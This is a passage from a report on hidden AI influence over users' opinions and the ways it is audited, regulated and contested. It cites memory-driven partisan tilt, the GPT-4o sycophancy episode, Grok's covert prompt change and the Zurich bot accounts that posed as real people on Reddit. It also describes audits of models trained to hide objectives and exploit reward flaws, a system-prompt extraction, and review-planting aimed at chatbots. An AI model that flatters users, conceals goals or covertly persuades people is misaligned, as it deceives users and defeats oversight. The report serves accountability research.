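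Outsiders can't see this traffic, but they can ask users for help. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how a Princeton team worked with 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the American midterms. Each person asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. AI models from two companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no information about which answers drew on memory.

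ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repeated answers without memory show how much difference to expect by chance. Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than that, roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. The team found no substantial change in tone or sources, so the tilt seems to lie in what the answers emphasised.

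None of the 160 users could have noticed a difference in slant of a tenth of a point. An auditor with a fresh account would have missed it too, because the account would have no history. An auditor who averaged the slant across all users would also have missed it, because the opposite tilts cancel out. The researchers found it only because they knew each person's party and compared every account with itself. The figures are preliminary, and the team did not measure whether anyone's vote changed.

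When these users asked whom to vote for, the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers. The results were very different in a test that required models to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on researchers who asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and forbade them to hedge. OpenAI's model named the Democrat 97% of the time, and xAI's Grok named the Republican 92% of the time. OpenAI's model chose the Democrat even in most heavily Republican districts (57 of 67).

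OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton figures support this objection for outright recommendations. But a forced choice can still reveal a preference that might affect what a model emphasises in ordinary answers, which is a reason to examine those answers more closely.

The forced choice also does not show which way a model leans in general. Grok favoured Republicans by this measure, but four months earlier the Post had found it citing left-leaning arguments more often, and the Americans who rated models for Westwood and colleagues in 2025 also saw it as leaning left. The difference may come partly from new versions and partly from the tests.

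### What auditors need access to

So far the auditors have mostly known what they were looking for. Finding a slant that nobody suspects is harder and may require more access than a chat window provides.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit of a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models during training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its training data and internals, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The experiment was small, but it suggests that auditors need access to a model's training data and internals.

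In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

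The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone, and between 52% and 58% of the time with its best tools, none of which examined the model's internals. One of these tools used a second AI to write many different openings for the model's replies, which the model then had to continue. Another had the model complete raw text outside the chat format, which sometimes exposed information that the model withheld in conversation. Tools that did examine the internals helped with some models but were less effective overall.

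The two results can be reconciled. Marks's teams could also read the training data, which the agent in AuditBench could not, and they were skilled people, while the agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had found. Their best tools need more access than Ana has, because an ordinary chat app doesn't let users write the start of the assistant's reply or switch off the chat format.

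Behaviours that models had learned from examples were harder to detect than those learned from documents describing them. Accidental slants may therefore be hard to detect, since they come from examples more often than from descriptions. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

Auditors studying influence on users may benefit most from access to the results of companies' own experiments, which they cannot get by questioning the model. These results would show directly how a new version changed people's behaviour.

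### Does European law let researchers in?

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with this designation, which include assessing risks to elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

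It is unclear whether this covers ordinary chats. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million European search users are only part of its audience, and that many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. In September, the German media-research institute Leibniz-HBI quoted the legal scholar Tobias Mast as saying that the Commission had not yet published the decision.

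The Act gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, and researchers at non-profit organisations can use it. This works for social media, where posts are public, but it provides little data on assistants, because chats with them are private. The second covers non-public data and is for researchers at recognised research institutions who study risks to society as a whole. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) says that a national regulator should normally decide on an application within 80 working days, and that companies can't refuse merely for commercial reasons. Researchers may have to work in a secure environment that no data leaves.

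In principle, researchers could use the second route to ask for the records of experiments on users. Progress has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, as Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, recorded in notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. (Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the campaign group AlgorithmWatch as already using this route to study Google's AI summaries, which presumably means that it has applied.)

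Bruns also notes that researchers have to guess what data a company holds before they can ask for it. The catalogues that companies must publish to help them are still superficial. The right to request data covers only designated services, so it would not cover the assistant in Declan's budgeting app, or the one on Ana's local news site even if that one ran on the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT.

### Slanted compared with what?

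The hardest objection to all of these audits is that they have no neutral point to measure from. If nobody can say what a fair answer is, a company can dismiss any finding of slant as the auditor's opinion. The companies partly concede this. Anthropic writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and OpenAI reports that even the example answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias.

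Auditors can judge the same answer differently depending on which of several baselines they use. Suppose Ana's town is evenly split on the apartment buildings, most economists who study housing expect new building to hold down rents, and last month's version of the assistant gave three arguments for the measure and two against.

| Baseline | Verdict on four arguments for and one against |
|---|---|
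| Symmetry between the sides | Slanted toward yes |
| Public opinion | Slanted toward yes |
| Expert consensus | Perhaps fair about rents, no verdict on how the street should look |
| An earlier version | Has moved toward yes |
| Ana's own earlier view | Pushed her away from it |

Symmetry is the easiest standard to test, and paired prompts depend on it. It suits questions about values, where neither side has a better claim to the truth. On questions of fact it can introduce bias, since an assistant that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead people. Symmetry also requires exactly two sides, which someone has to choose.

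Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues before Sweden's election. The researchers compared each text's position with those of the Swedish parties. Most models landed near the middle and favoured no single party, while Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

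The political center differs between countries. A model's answer about public health care might be centrist in Stockholm and left-wing in Dallas. Public opinion also changes over time, and assistants may contribute to the change. If every assistant gradually drew the public toward one side, their slant would appear to shrink to an auditor who used public opinion as the baseline.

Where experts agree, relying on their consensus avoids both problems. In the experiment with ChatGPT and economic beliefs, for example, expert consensus justified calling the chatbot's arguments corrections. Experts can tell Ana what will probably happen to rents, but they have no special authority on whether lower rents are worth having taller buildings on the street. The trial with the 50 analysts also suggests that as more experts work with AI agents, their agreement may come partly from the systems being audited.

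An auditor can compare an assistant with an earlier version without deciding what counts as fair. This works well for detecting sudden changes, such as the new line in Declan's app. But the earlier version may also have been slanted, and a company that compares each version only with the one before could miss a steady drift. Ten updates that each move the answers a tenth of a point in the same direction add up to a full point, even though no single update looks important. The auditor therefore needs to keep one old version as a fixed reference.

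An audit needs to know people's earlier views to measure how far an assistant moved them, but those views can't show whether they should have moved. Auditors may still be tempted to use the user's earlier view as the baseline, because the complaint is that an assistant changed somebody's mind. By that standard, an assistant that talks a man out of a conspiracy theory counts as a powerful influence, while one that flatters him and leaves his view unchanged counts as no influence at all. The tilt toward each user's party that the Princeton team found would also look harmless.

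Audits are still useful without a neutral point, because they can find an influence without judging it. If 4,900 people use the assistant with an extra line in its prompt, another 4,900 use it without the line, and the first group ends up more favourable to the housing measure, then the line changed their opinions, whatever a fair answer would have been. The company can no longer deny that the line had an effect, though it can argue that the change was for the better.

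An auditor needs a baseline to call the assistant slanted, and should name it and report the results under at least one other. In Ana's case, the assistant is slanted whether the baseline is symmetry or public opinion, so the company could not blame the finding on an arbitrary choice of baseline. The company could still defend the answer by citing the economists, but critics could then ask why an answer that relied on economists left out everything they don't study.

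## What has happened when hidden AI influence came to light?

In three episodes from 2024 and 2025, hidden AI influence came to light without anyone auditing for it. In two of them, users of ChatGPT and Grok noticed within days or hours that their assistant had changed. In the third, members of a debating forum had been arguing with AI and found out only because the people responsible admitted it.

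### Strangers on a debating forum

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a point called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates from accounts that passed for ordinary members, although the forum bans such comments.

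The researchers' unsigned summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment, which their software assigned to posts at random. The first kind used only the post. The second also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model that the researchers had trained on comments with deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, had a model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and usually waited about 15 minutes before posting it, as a person might.

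The first two kinds earned deltas 17% and 18% of the time, and the third 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by ordinary members. These figures are shaky because the accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers counted only 478 after discarding posts that were later deleted. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, criticises the lack of controls for deleted posts and other bots.

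If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. The people who awarded those deltas knew their minds had changed and could identify the comment that had changed them. They traced the influence on them far better than the data analysts in Anthropic's trial did, but they could not tell who had written the comment or why.

It matters who wrote these comments because many of them offered personal experience as evidence, as well as arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a survivor of statutory rape and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Earlier experiments found that an AI label hardly weakens a written argument, but a reader who learns that no such person exists loses part of the evidence, much like someone who learns that a picture of a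 flood was AI-generated.

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) had a language model classify all 1,532 comments. In 42.9%, the account claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession or a past trauma, and 46.1% referred to the identity of the person it was answering or of a group under discussion. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and nearly two-thirds appealed to personal experience.

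In earlier research on the same forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed call the difference a signature of the hidden accounts. It would have been hard to spot at the time, because a single comment that cites a law and a personal experience looks like a good comment. They have not yet compared the AI's comments with human comments from the same discussions, which would cover the same topics.

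### Did anyone complain before the researchers confessed?

Users apparently never raised concerns during the experiment that AI might have written the comments. *Can AI Change Your View?* is the source for this claim, which suits the researchers' argument that such accounts could blend into online communities. The researchers also would not have seen a private report to the moderators. But the moderators say they learned of the experiment from the researchers, and no earlier complaint has come to light.

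Reddit's software detected the accounts better than its users did. Its spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other people, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. A Reddit spokesperson also said that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Yet Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company did not know about the experiment until it was over (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Both statements can be true, since a filter can flag a suspicious account without revealing who runs it or what it is for. Nobody told forum members about the detections, so they could not use them as grounds to object.

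Before the study began, the university's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without doing either.

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended. The moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, but the researchers refused, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The moderators also complained to the university. It replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher but had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the study was important and its risks were minimal (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics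 concerns* (2025)).

On 26 April, 40 days after first hearing from the researchers, the moderators told the forum's members about the study. About 1,500 comments followed within days, and Lee announced that Reddit would make formal legal demands. By early May, the researchers had apologised, agreed not to publish and stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

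In about ten days of public argument, the moderators got what they had failed to get in 40 days of private argument. Reddit also threatened legal action during those ten days, so the members' anger may not have been the only cause. The publicity also led to harassment, with one of the researchers reporting dozens of death threats.

The outcome punished the researchers and protected future users, but it did little for the people who had awarded the deltas. Those users could now discount a false life story, but the moderators could not tell them whether they would have changed their minds without it. Because the researchers will not publish, outsiders will probably never be able to check how persuasive the comments were.

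### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. It praised almost any idea, according to VentureBeat (2025), and supported some delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

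OpenAI did not intend to make its model sycophantic. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

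OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial that gave the new version to a small number of users, they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

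The company went with the numbers and launched. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial may have misled OpenAI because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like answers that flatter them. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem with users' ratings of Claude. The trial may also have been too small to reveal a rare problem. If one user in 10,000 is disturbed enough to complain publicly, a trial with 20,000 people would produce about two complaints, which nobody would notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would produce 50,000 complaints.

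Those users could also compare ChatGPT's replies with what they remembered from the week before, and compare screenshots with other people. Reports of flattery spread over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Critics could also cite OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. Because OpenAI had published this rule, he did not have to argue that flattery is wrong.

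A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator tried to find the cause from outside OpenAI. He claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt, which he compared with the prompt in use after the rollback. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as a quick fix and traced the problem mainly to training. The differences between the two prompts might therefore reflect the fix more than the cause, and someone who had only the prompts could easily have misidentified the cause.

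Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be slight, but it has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether it keeps this promise, though they cannot easily check whether it follows its testers' advice. Announcements also give users the kind of date that helped Declan.

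The rollback could only change ChatGPT's future answers. Someone who had quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT called their business plan brilliant would still be out of work and might still believe the praise.

### Grok changes the subject

On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began replying to people on the social network X with claims of a genocide of white people in South Africa. The claims were false and often had nothing to do with the question. In one case, a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Users soon noticed, and the episode lasted only a few hours (heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*).

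Within two days, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 on the morning of the incident, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, to have staff watch for problems around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every edit (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). In February, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources.

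Users noticed the effect of the new instruction because Grok brought up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. They would have had much less reason to suspect an instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible. Users could not tell from Grok's replies alone whether the cause was an instruction or training.

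Published prompts should let anyone spot a new instruction on the day it appears, but only if the published files are complete. The first serious test came in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI put part of the blame on a line in the prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts. Checking the public files every morning would have given no warning, and people once again learned of the problem from what Grok wrote.

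Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the files by hand and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Because xAI had promised to publish its prompts, he could use the public record to show that it had left a line out, but only after xAI itself had quoted that line.

xAI did not abandon the practice. In November 2025, its public files still included prompts for Grok 4 and for the Grok account on X, as well as text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed the collection a year after xAI created it. That the files remain online does not show that they match the instructions Grok receives, however, and in July 2025 they did not.

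### Planted recommendations

The clearest recent example of subtle commercial influence requires no access to an AI company. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes how a brand can buy an old Reddit account, post what reads like a satisfied customer's review, and pay for enough votes to make the post prominent. ChatGPT may then repeat the review as the opinion of Reddit users. Novaknown estimates that a post needs roughly 20 votes to reach the range that chatbots quote, which would cost about 40 cents at two cents a vote. Reddit asks for proof that a human runs an account only when it already suspects that one doesn't.

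So far this is only a method, whereas the other three cases each had a known victim and a complaint that somebody answered. But it shows how a case could stay hidden. Suppose a woman asks an assistant which pushchair to buy, and it recommends one that it says parents on Reddit like. The assistant has no instruction to promote that pushchair, and nothing in its training favours the brand. The AI company could publish every system prompt it has ever used without revealing the advertisement. To find it, someone would need a record of the web pages the assistant read before answering, and evidence from Reddit of who posted the review and bought the votes.

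If the assistant gave a link, the woman could follow it, but she would find a review that looks much like a real one. A rival manufacturer has more reason to investigate, though it would still need Reddit's help to prove anything.

### The cases nobody finds

Users noticed the influence only when it was abrupt or crude. Any of the three cases could have turned out differently.

| Case | Time until the public knew | What gave it away | What might have kept it hidden |
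|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | More than five months | The researchers told the moderators | Saying nothing |
| GPT-4o update | A few days | Flattery that was much stronger than the week before | Spreading the change over many updates |
| Grok's prompt | A few hours | Political claims in answers about other subjects | Limiting the instruction to relevant questions |

None of the steps in the last column would have been difficult. The Zurich researchers planned from the start to disclose their experiment, which a company selling pushchairs or a government running a propaganda campaign would not do. Tom Bartlett, who covered the experiment for The Atlantic, said in NPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) that he doubts anyone would know about it if the researchers had kept quiet.

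Generalising from known cases is risky because influence that nobody discovers never becomes a case. Suppose companies and campaigns make 100 hidden attempts at influence, 20 crude and 80 subtle. If people discover 90% of the crude attempts and 5% of the subtle ones, the public will hear about 18 crude attempts and 4 subtle ones. Crude attempts would make up about four-fifths of known cases but only one-fifth of all attempts. A reader of the news would wrongly conclude that hidden influence is usually clumsy and that users are good at catching it.

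Collecting more known cases does not show how many attempts went undiscovered. The Zurich experiment is an exception because the researchers knew how many hidden accounts they had created, so the share detected can be calculated. Reddit's filters caught 21 of the 34 accounts, or 62%, and users seem to have identified none. The filters may have reacted to spam-like behaviour that a more careful operator would avoid, so 62% could be too high for other campaigns.

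Researchers could repeat this kind of test without deceiving people who never agreed to it. The moderators of r/changemyview say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. A forum's members could vote to allow a few undisclosed AI accounts at some point in the coming year, if the researchers agree to identify them all afterwards. Members who knew about the test would probably be more suspicious than usual, so if they still missed most of the accounts, users who hadn't been told would likely miss them too.

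## Can others object for people who noticed nothing?

Ana never suspected her assistant, so she will not complain about it. But a reporter could ask the assistant about the housing measure from twenty different accounts, find the same slant in nearly every answer and publish the results. The firm would then face an objection that none of the affected users had raised.

### A power that can go unused

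Contestability is a power people can have without ever using it. Pettit distinguishes active protest from a "standby" kind, in which citizens are ready to protest if they see an abuse. Other bodies can do either on citizens' behalf, and he gives independent campaign groups, inspectorates and citizens' assemblies as examples.

Restaurant inspections work this way. Diners cannot see salmonella, and few read inspectors' reports. They still have some control over the kitchen because an inspector can test it and close it on their behalf, and the cook knows this.

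A firm might likewise decide not to slant its assistant because an outsider could discover the slant. Suppose a hidden instruction would earn the firm €1 million, and getting caught would cost it €20 million. The instruction loses money on average if the chance of discovery is above 5%, no matter who discovers it. This risk deters only deliberate slants, since a firm cannot weigh the cost of a slant it doesn't know about.

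Someone other than the influenced person can notice the influence, but discovery alone is not enough. If an engineer at the firm finds the tilt in a routine test and says nothing, the influence is no easier to contest than before. The visibility precondition should therefore require that whoever can discover the influence is also independent enough to object to it.

The reporter's story might get the firm to fix the assistant, but if Ana never finds out, her opinion will still rest on a one-sided answer, and nobody else can weigh the missing arguments for her. She also can't seek a remedy for herself, or say so if she disagrees with the complaint made on her behalf.

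The man who voted no is in a better position. Under Pettit's test, he needs good reason to put his defeat down to bad luck, and he can have that without knowing what the assistant told each voter. It may be enough to know that someone independent examines assistants before a vote and publishes the findings. Proxies can therefore give people some control over the firm, but they can't restore Ana's control over her own opinion.

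### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for violations by examining a sample of what an agency does. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and complain, and waits for them to do so. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, which save it from spending time on agencies that nobody is unhappy with.

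A regulator can rely on complaints only if the people harmed know about the harm. Suppose a regulator supervises two assistants with 10,000 users each. One wrongly tells 100 people that they have missed a tax deadline, and 50 of them complain. The other slants its answers about pensions for all 10,000, and 20 people complain, no more than would complain about a fair assistant. A regulator who follows the complaints will investigate the tax error but not the pension advice.

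Complaints can also be lopsided. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, examined how uneven signals from the media, interest groups and constituents lead to uneven political control. Lopsided complaints about an AI could give it an overall slant it didn't have before. For example, an assistant might lean against one party on ten subjects and against its rival on ten others. If the first party's supporters are well organised and get eight of the ten slants against it corrected, while the rival's supporters get only two corrected, the assistant will then lean against the first party on two subjects and against its rival on eight, even though every complaint was justified.

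Police patrols avoid this problem but require more resources. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that a legislator can learn what an agency is doing by inspecting it, by asking it, or by asking a knowledgeable outsider. Inspection takes time away from her other work, the agency may prefer to keep quiet, and the outsider may have reasons to mislead her. If she can't spare the time to inspect, she may not learn what the agency knows, however many people she asks.

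Checking answers for slant has become much cheaper because language models can grade thousands of them. Measuring a small effect on people still takes thousands of participants. Patrols are therefore a practical way to find slanted answers, but regulators could afford to measure the effects of only a few of those answers.

### Complaining without proof

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about secret surveillance. Five German lawyers, including a judge and a prosecutor, challenged a 1968 law that let the authorities open letters and tap telephones without always telling those affected afterwards. None of the five could show that anyone had listened to them, but the European Court of Human Rights let them complain anyway in *Klass v. Germany* (1978). The court reasoned that a state could otherwise take away people's rights simply by keeping them unaware of the violation.

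The five lost their case. The court accepted that telling targets afterwards could reveal the authorities' methods and spoil investigations that last for years. It was satisfied that others could check the surveillance in the meantime, since an independent commission reviewed the orders and a board of five members of parliament, including some from the opposition, supervised the system. The German authorities also had to notify a target once doing so would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance.

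*Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) had the opposite outcome. Roman Zakharov, who edited for a publishing company, objected to equipment that gave the security services direct access to calls and that mobile networks had to install. The court asked whether the law could affect him and whether Russia offered him an effective remedy. The law could affect anyone with a mobile phone, and the remedies were of little use because a person had to prove an interception that the authorities never disclosed. Zakharov therefore didn't have to show that he was a likely target, and he won. Russia's technical rules also prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions, so supervisors could not have discovered the unlawful ones.

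*Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010) falls between these cases. It approved a British tribunal that investigates complaints from anyone who suspects surveillance, whether or not the authorities have notified them. A tribunal for AI could work similarly. If Ana suspected that her assistant had hidden instructions about the housing measure, she could complain without evidence, and the tribunal would inspect the system prompts for her.

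The comparison with wiretapping fails when a slant comes from training, because there is no order for a tribunal to find, as there is with a wiretap. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds states, and applies to private firms only indirectly, through a state's duty to protect people. Nor can a court erase an opinion the way it can have a recording destroyed.

However, Ana has a stronger claim to be notified than the target of a wiretap does. The police may have to keep a wiretap secret because a suspect who learns of it will change phones. A firm that has finished promoting a ballot measure has no comparable excuse for keeping the promotion secret.

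### Testers who never wanted an apartment

American housing law lets people expose a wrong that its victims can't see. In 1978, two testers for a fair-housing group, Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, asked a Virginia property company, Havens Realty, about apartments. The company repeatedly told Coleman that it had none available, but told Willis that it had some. An ordinary applicant in Coleman's place would have had no reason to doubt the answer, but the testers compared what they had been told.

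In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue under the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to tell anyone, because of their race, that an available home is unavailable. The company had done this to her, and it didn't matter that she had expected a lie and never meant to rent. Willis could not sue on that ground because the company had told him the truth. The group could also sue for itself if the company's conduct had drained resources from its work helping people find homes.

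Paired testers look for differences in treatment, so they will find nothing if Ana's assistant gives everyone in town the same one-sided answer. They would be better at detecting slants that depend on the user, such as the small tilt toward people's own parties that the Princeton team found in ChatGPT. To detect a slant that is the same for everyone, auditors have to vary the request instead of the person asking.

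The larger difference is that Congress had given Coleman a legal right not to be told a particular kind of lie. Ana's assistant told her nothing false, and American law gives her no general right to a balanced answer, so a tester who received the same answer would have no grounds to sue. It is also harder for campaign groups to sue than it once was. In 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, the Supreme Court called *Havens* unusual and held that a group cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose something.

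### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several other conditions also hold. The ban applies to the companies that supply a system and the businesses that use it, so the developer and the news site could both be responsible for what Ana's assistant did. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how authorities should interpret each condition, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the conditions mean.

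Suppose that Ana's assistant had a hidden instruction to favour the measure, as Declan's had one to favour keeping a pension invested. The conditions would apply to them roughly as follows:

| Condition | Ana's vote | Declan's pension |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, since the instruction was hidden but every statement was true | Arguable, and stronger if the assistant never mentioned the commission |
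| A marked loss of the ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since she heard little of the other side | Likely, if it left out the fund's charges |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Possible | Possible |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Doubtful | Depends on how much he stands to lose |

The European Commission reads "subliminal" broadly, to include techniques that leave people unaware of an influence, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or opinions. Most of its examples are images too brief to notice or sounds hidden beneath other sounds, but one is misdirection, drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. Ana's answer did something like that. A court might still find that it wasn't subliminal, since she could read every word on the screen and the Commission wants authorities to interpret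 the bans narrowly.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's ratings of its answers, as ChatGPT learned to flatter in April 2025. A firm can avoid the ban if the behaviour was incidental and the firm took suitable precautions. This gives firms a reason to test their assistants, whereas a duty to disclose only what they know discourages testing.

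The ban also makes attribution easier. An authority only has to prove that the technique was likely to affect an average member of the group it reached, not that it changed anyone's decision. When manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can consider a particular individual instead. A replay of Declan's questions or a randomised trial might therefore be enough evidence.

Harm is the condition that diffuse influence will most often fail to meet. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. If high charges cost Declan €3,000 a year for 20 years, he would lose €60,000, which an authority could well call significant. Ana lost no money and suffered no distress. A referendum that went the wrong way might count as harm to society, but the guidelines mention such harm only as something that may compound the other kinds.

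Adding up small harms may not bring them under the ban. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected and the build-up of effects over time both count, but the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. If an assistant steers 100,000 people toward a slightly worse savings account and each loses €20, the total loss is €2 million, but the ban probably doesn't apply. The ban also excludes "minor influence" on behaviour, which would describe the one-point shift in Kalla's eight-week experiment.

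Small individual effects usually put diffuse influence outside Article 5(1)(a), though a lack of intent does not. A gradual change in what people value would be particularly hard to bring under the article. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the test for influence on values and opinions highly subjective. It also suggests that political targeting based on people's profiles could affect citizens significantly in the data-protection sense without causing them significant harm under the AI Act.

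Declan could also turn to EU consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm. Under that law, even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it deceptively. The law is unlikely to help Ana, because her vote was not a purchase.

### Who can complain, and what has happened so far

Under the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, even if they are not a victim of it. Authorities can also act on their own initiative. But they only have to take a complaint into account, so a complainant cannot force them to investigate.

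The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that its AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, has its own online complaint tool. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a complaint must name the country where the incident happened and describe the breach in detail. A reporter with twenty sets of answers could describe the breach, but Ana could describe only a helpful conversation.

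EU law also lets approved consumer organisations go to court over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers as a group. They can get an order stopping a breach without instructions from the consumers or proof that any of them lost money. Of all these arrangements, this comes closest to letting someone object for people who noticed nothing, but the organisation still has to find a breach.

When someone does object, authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order it to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

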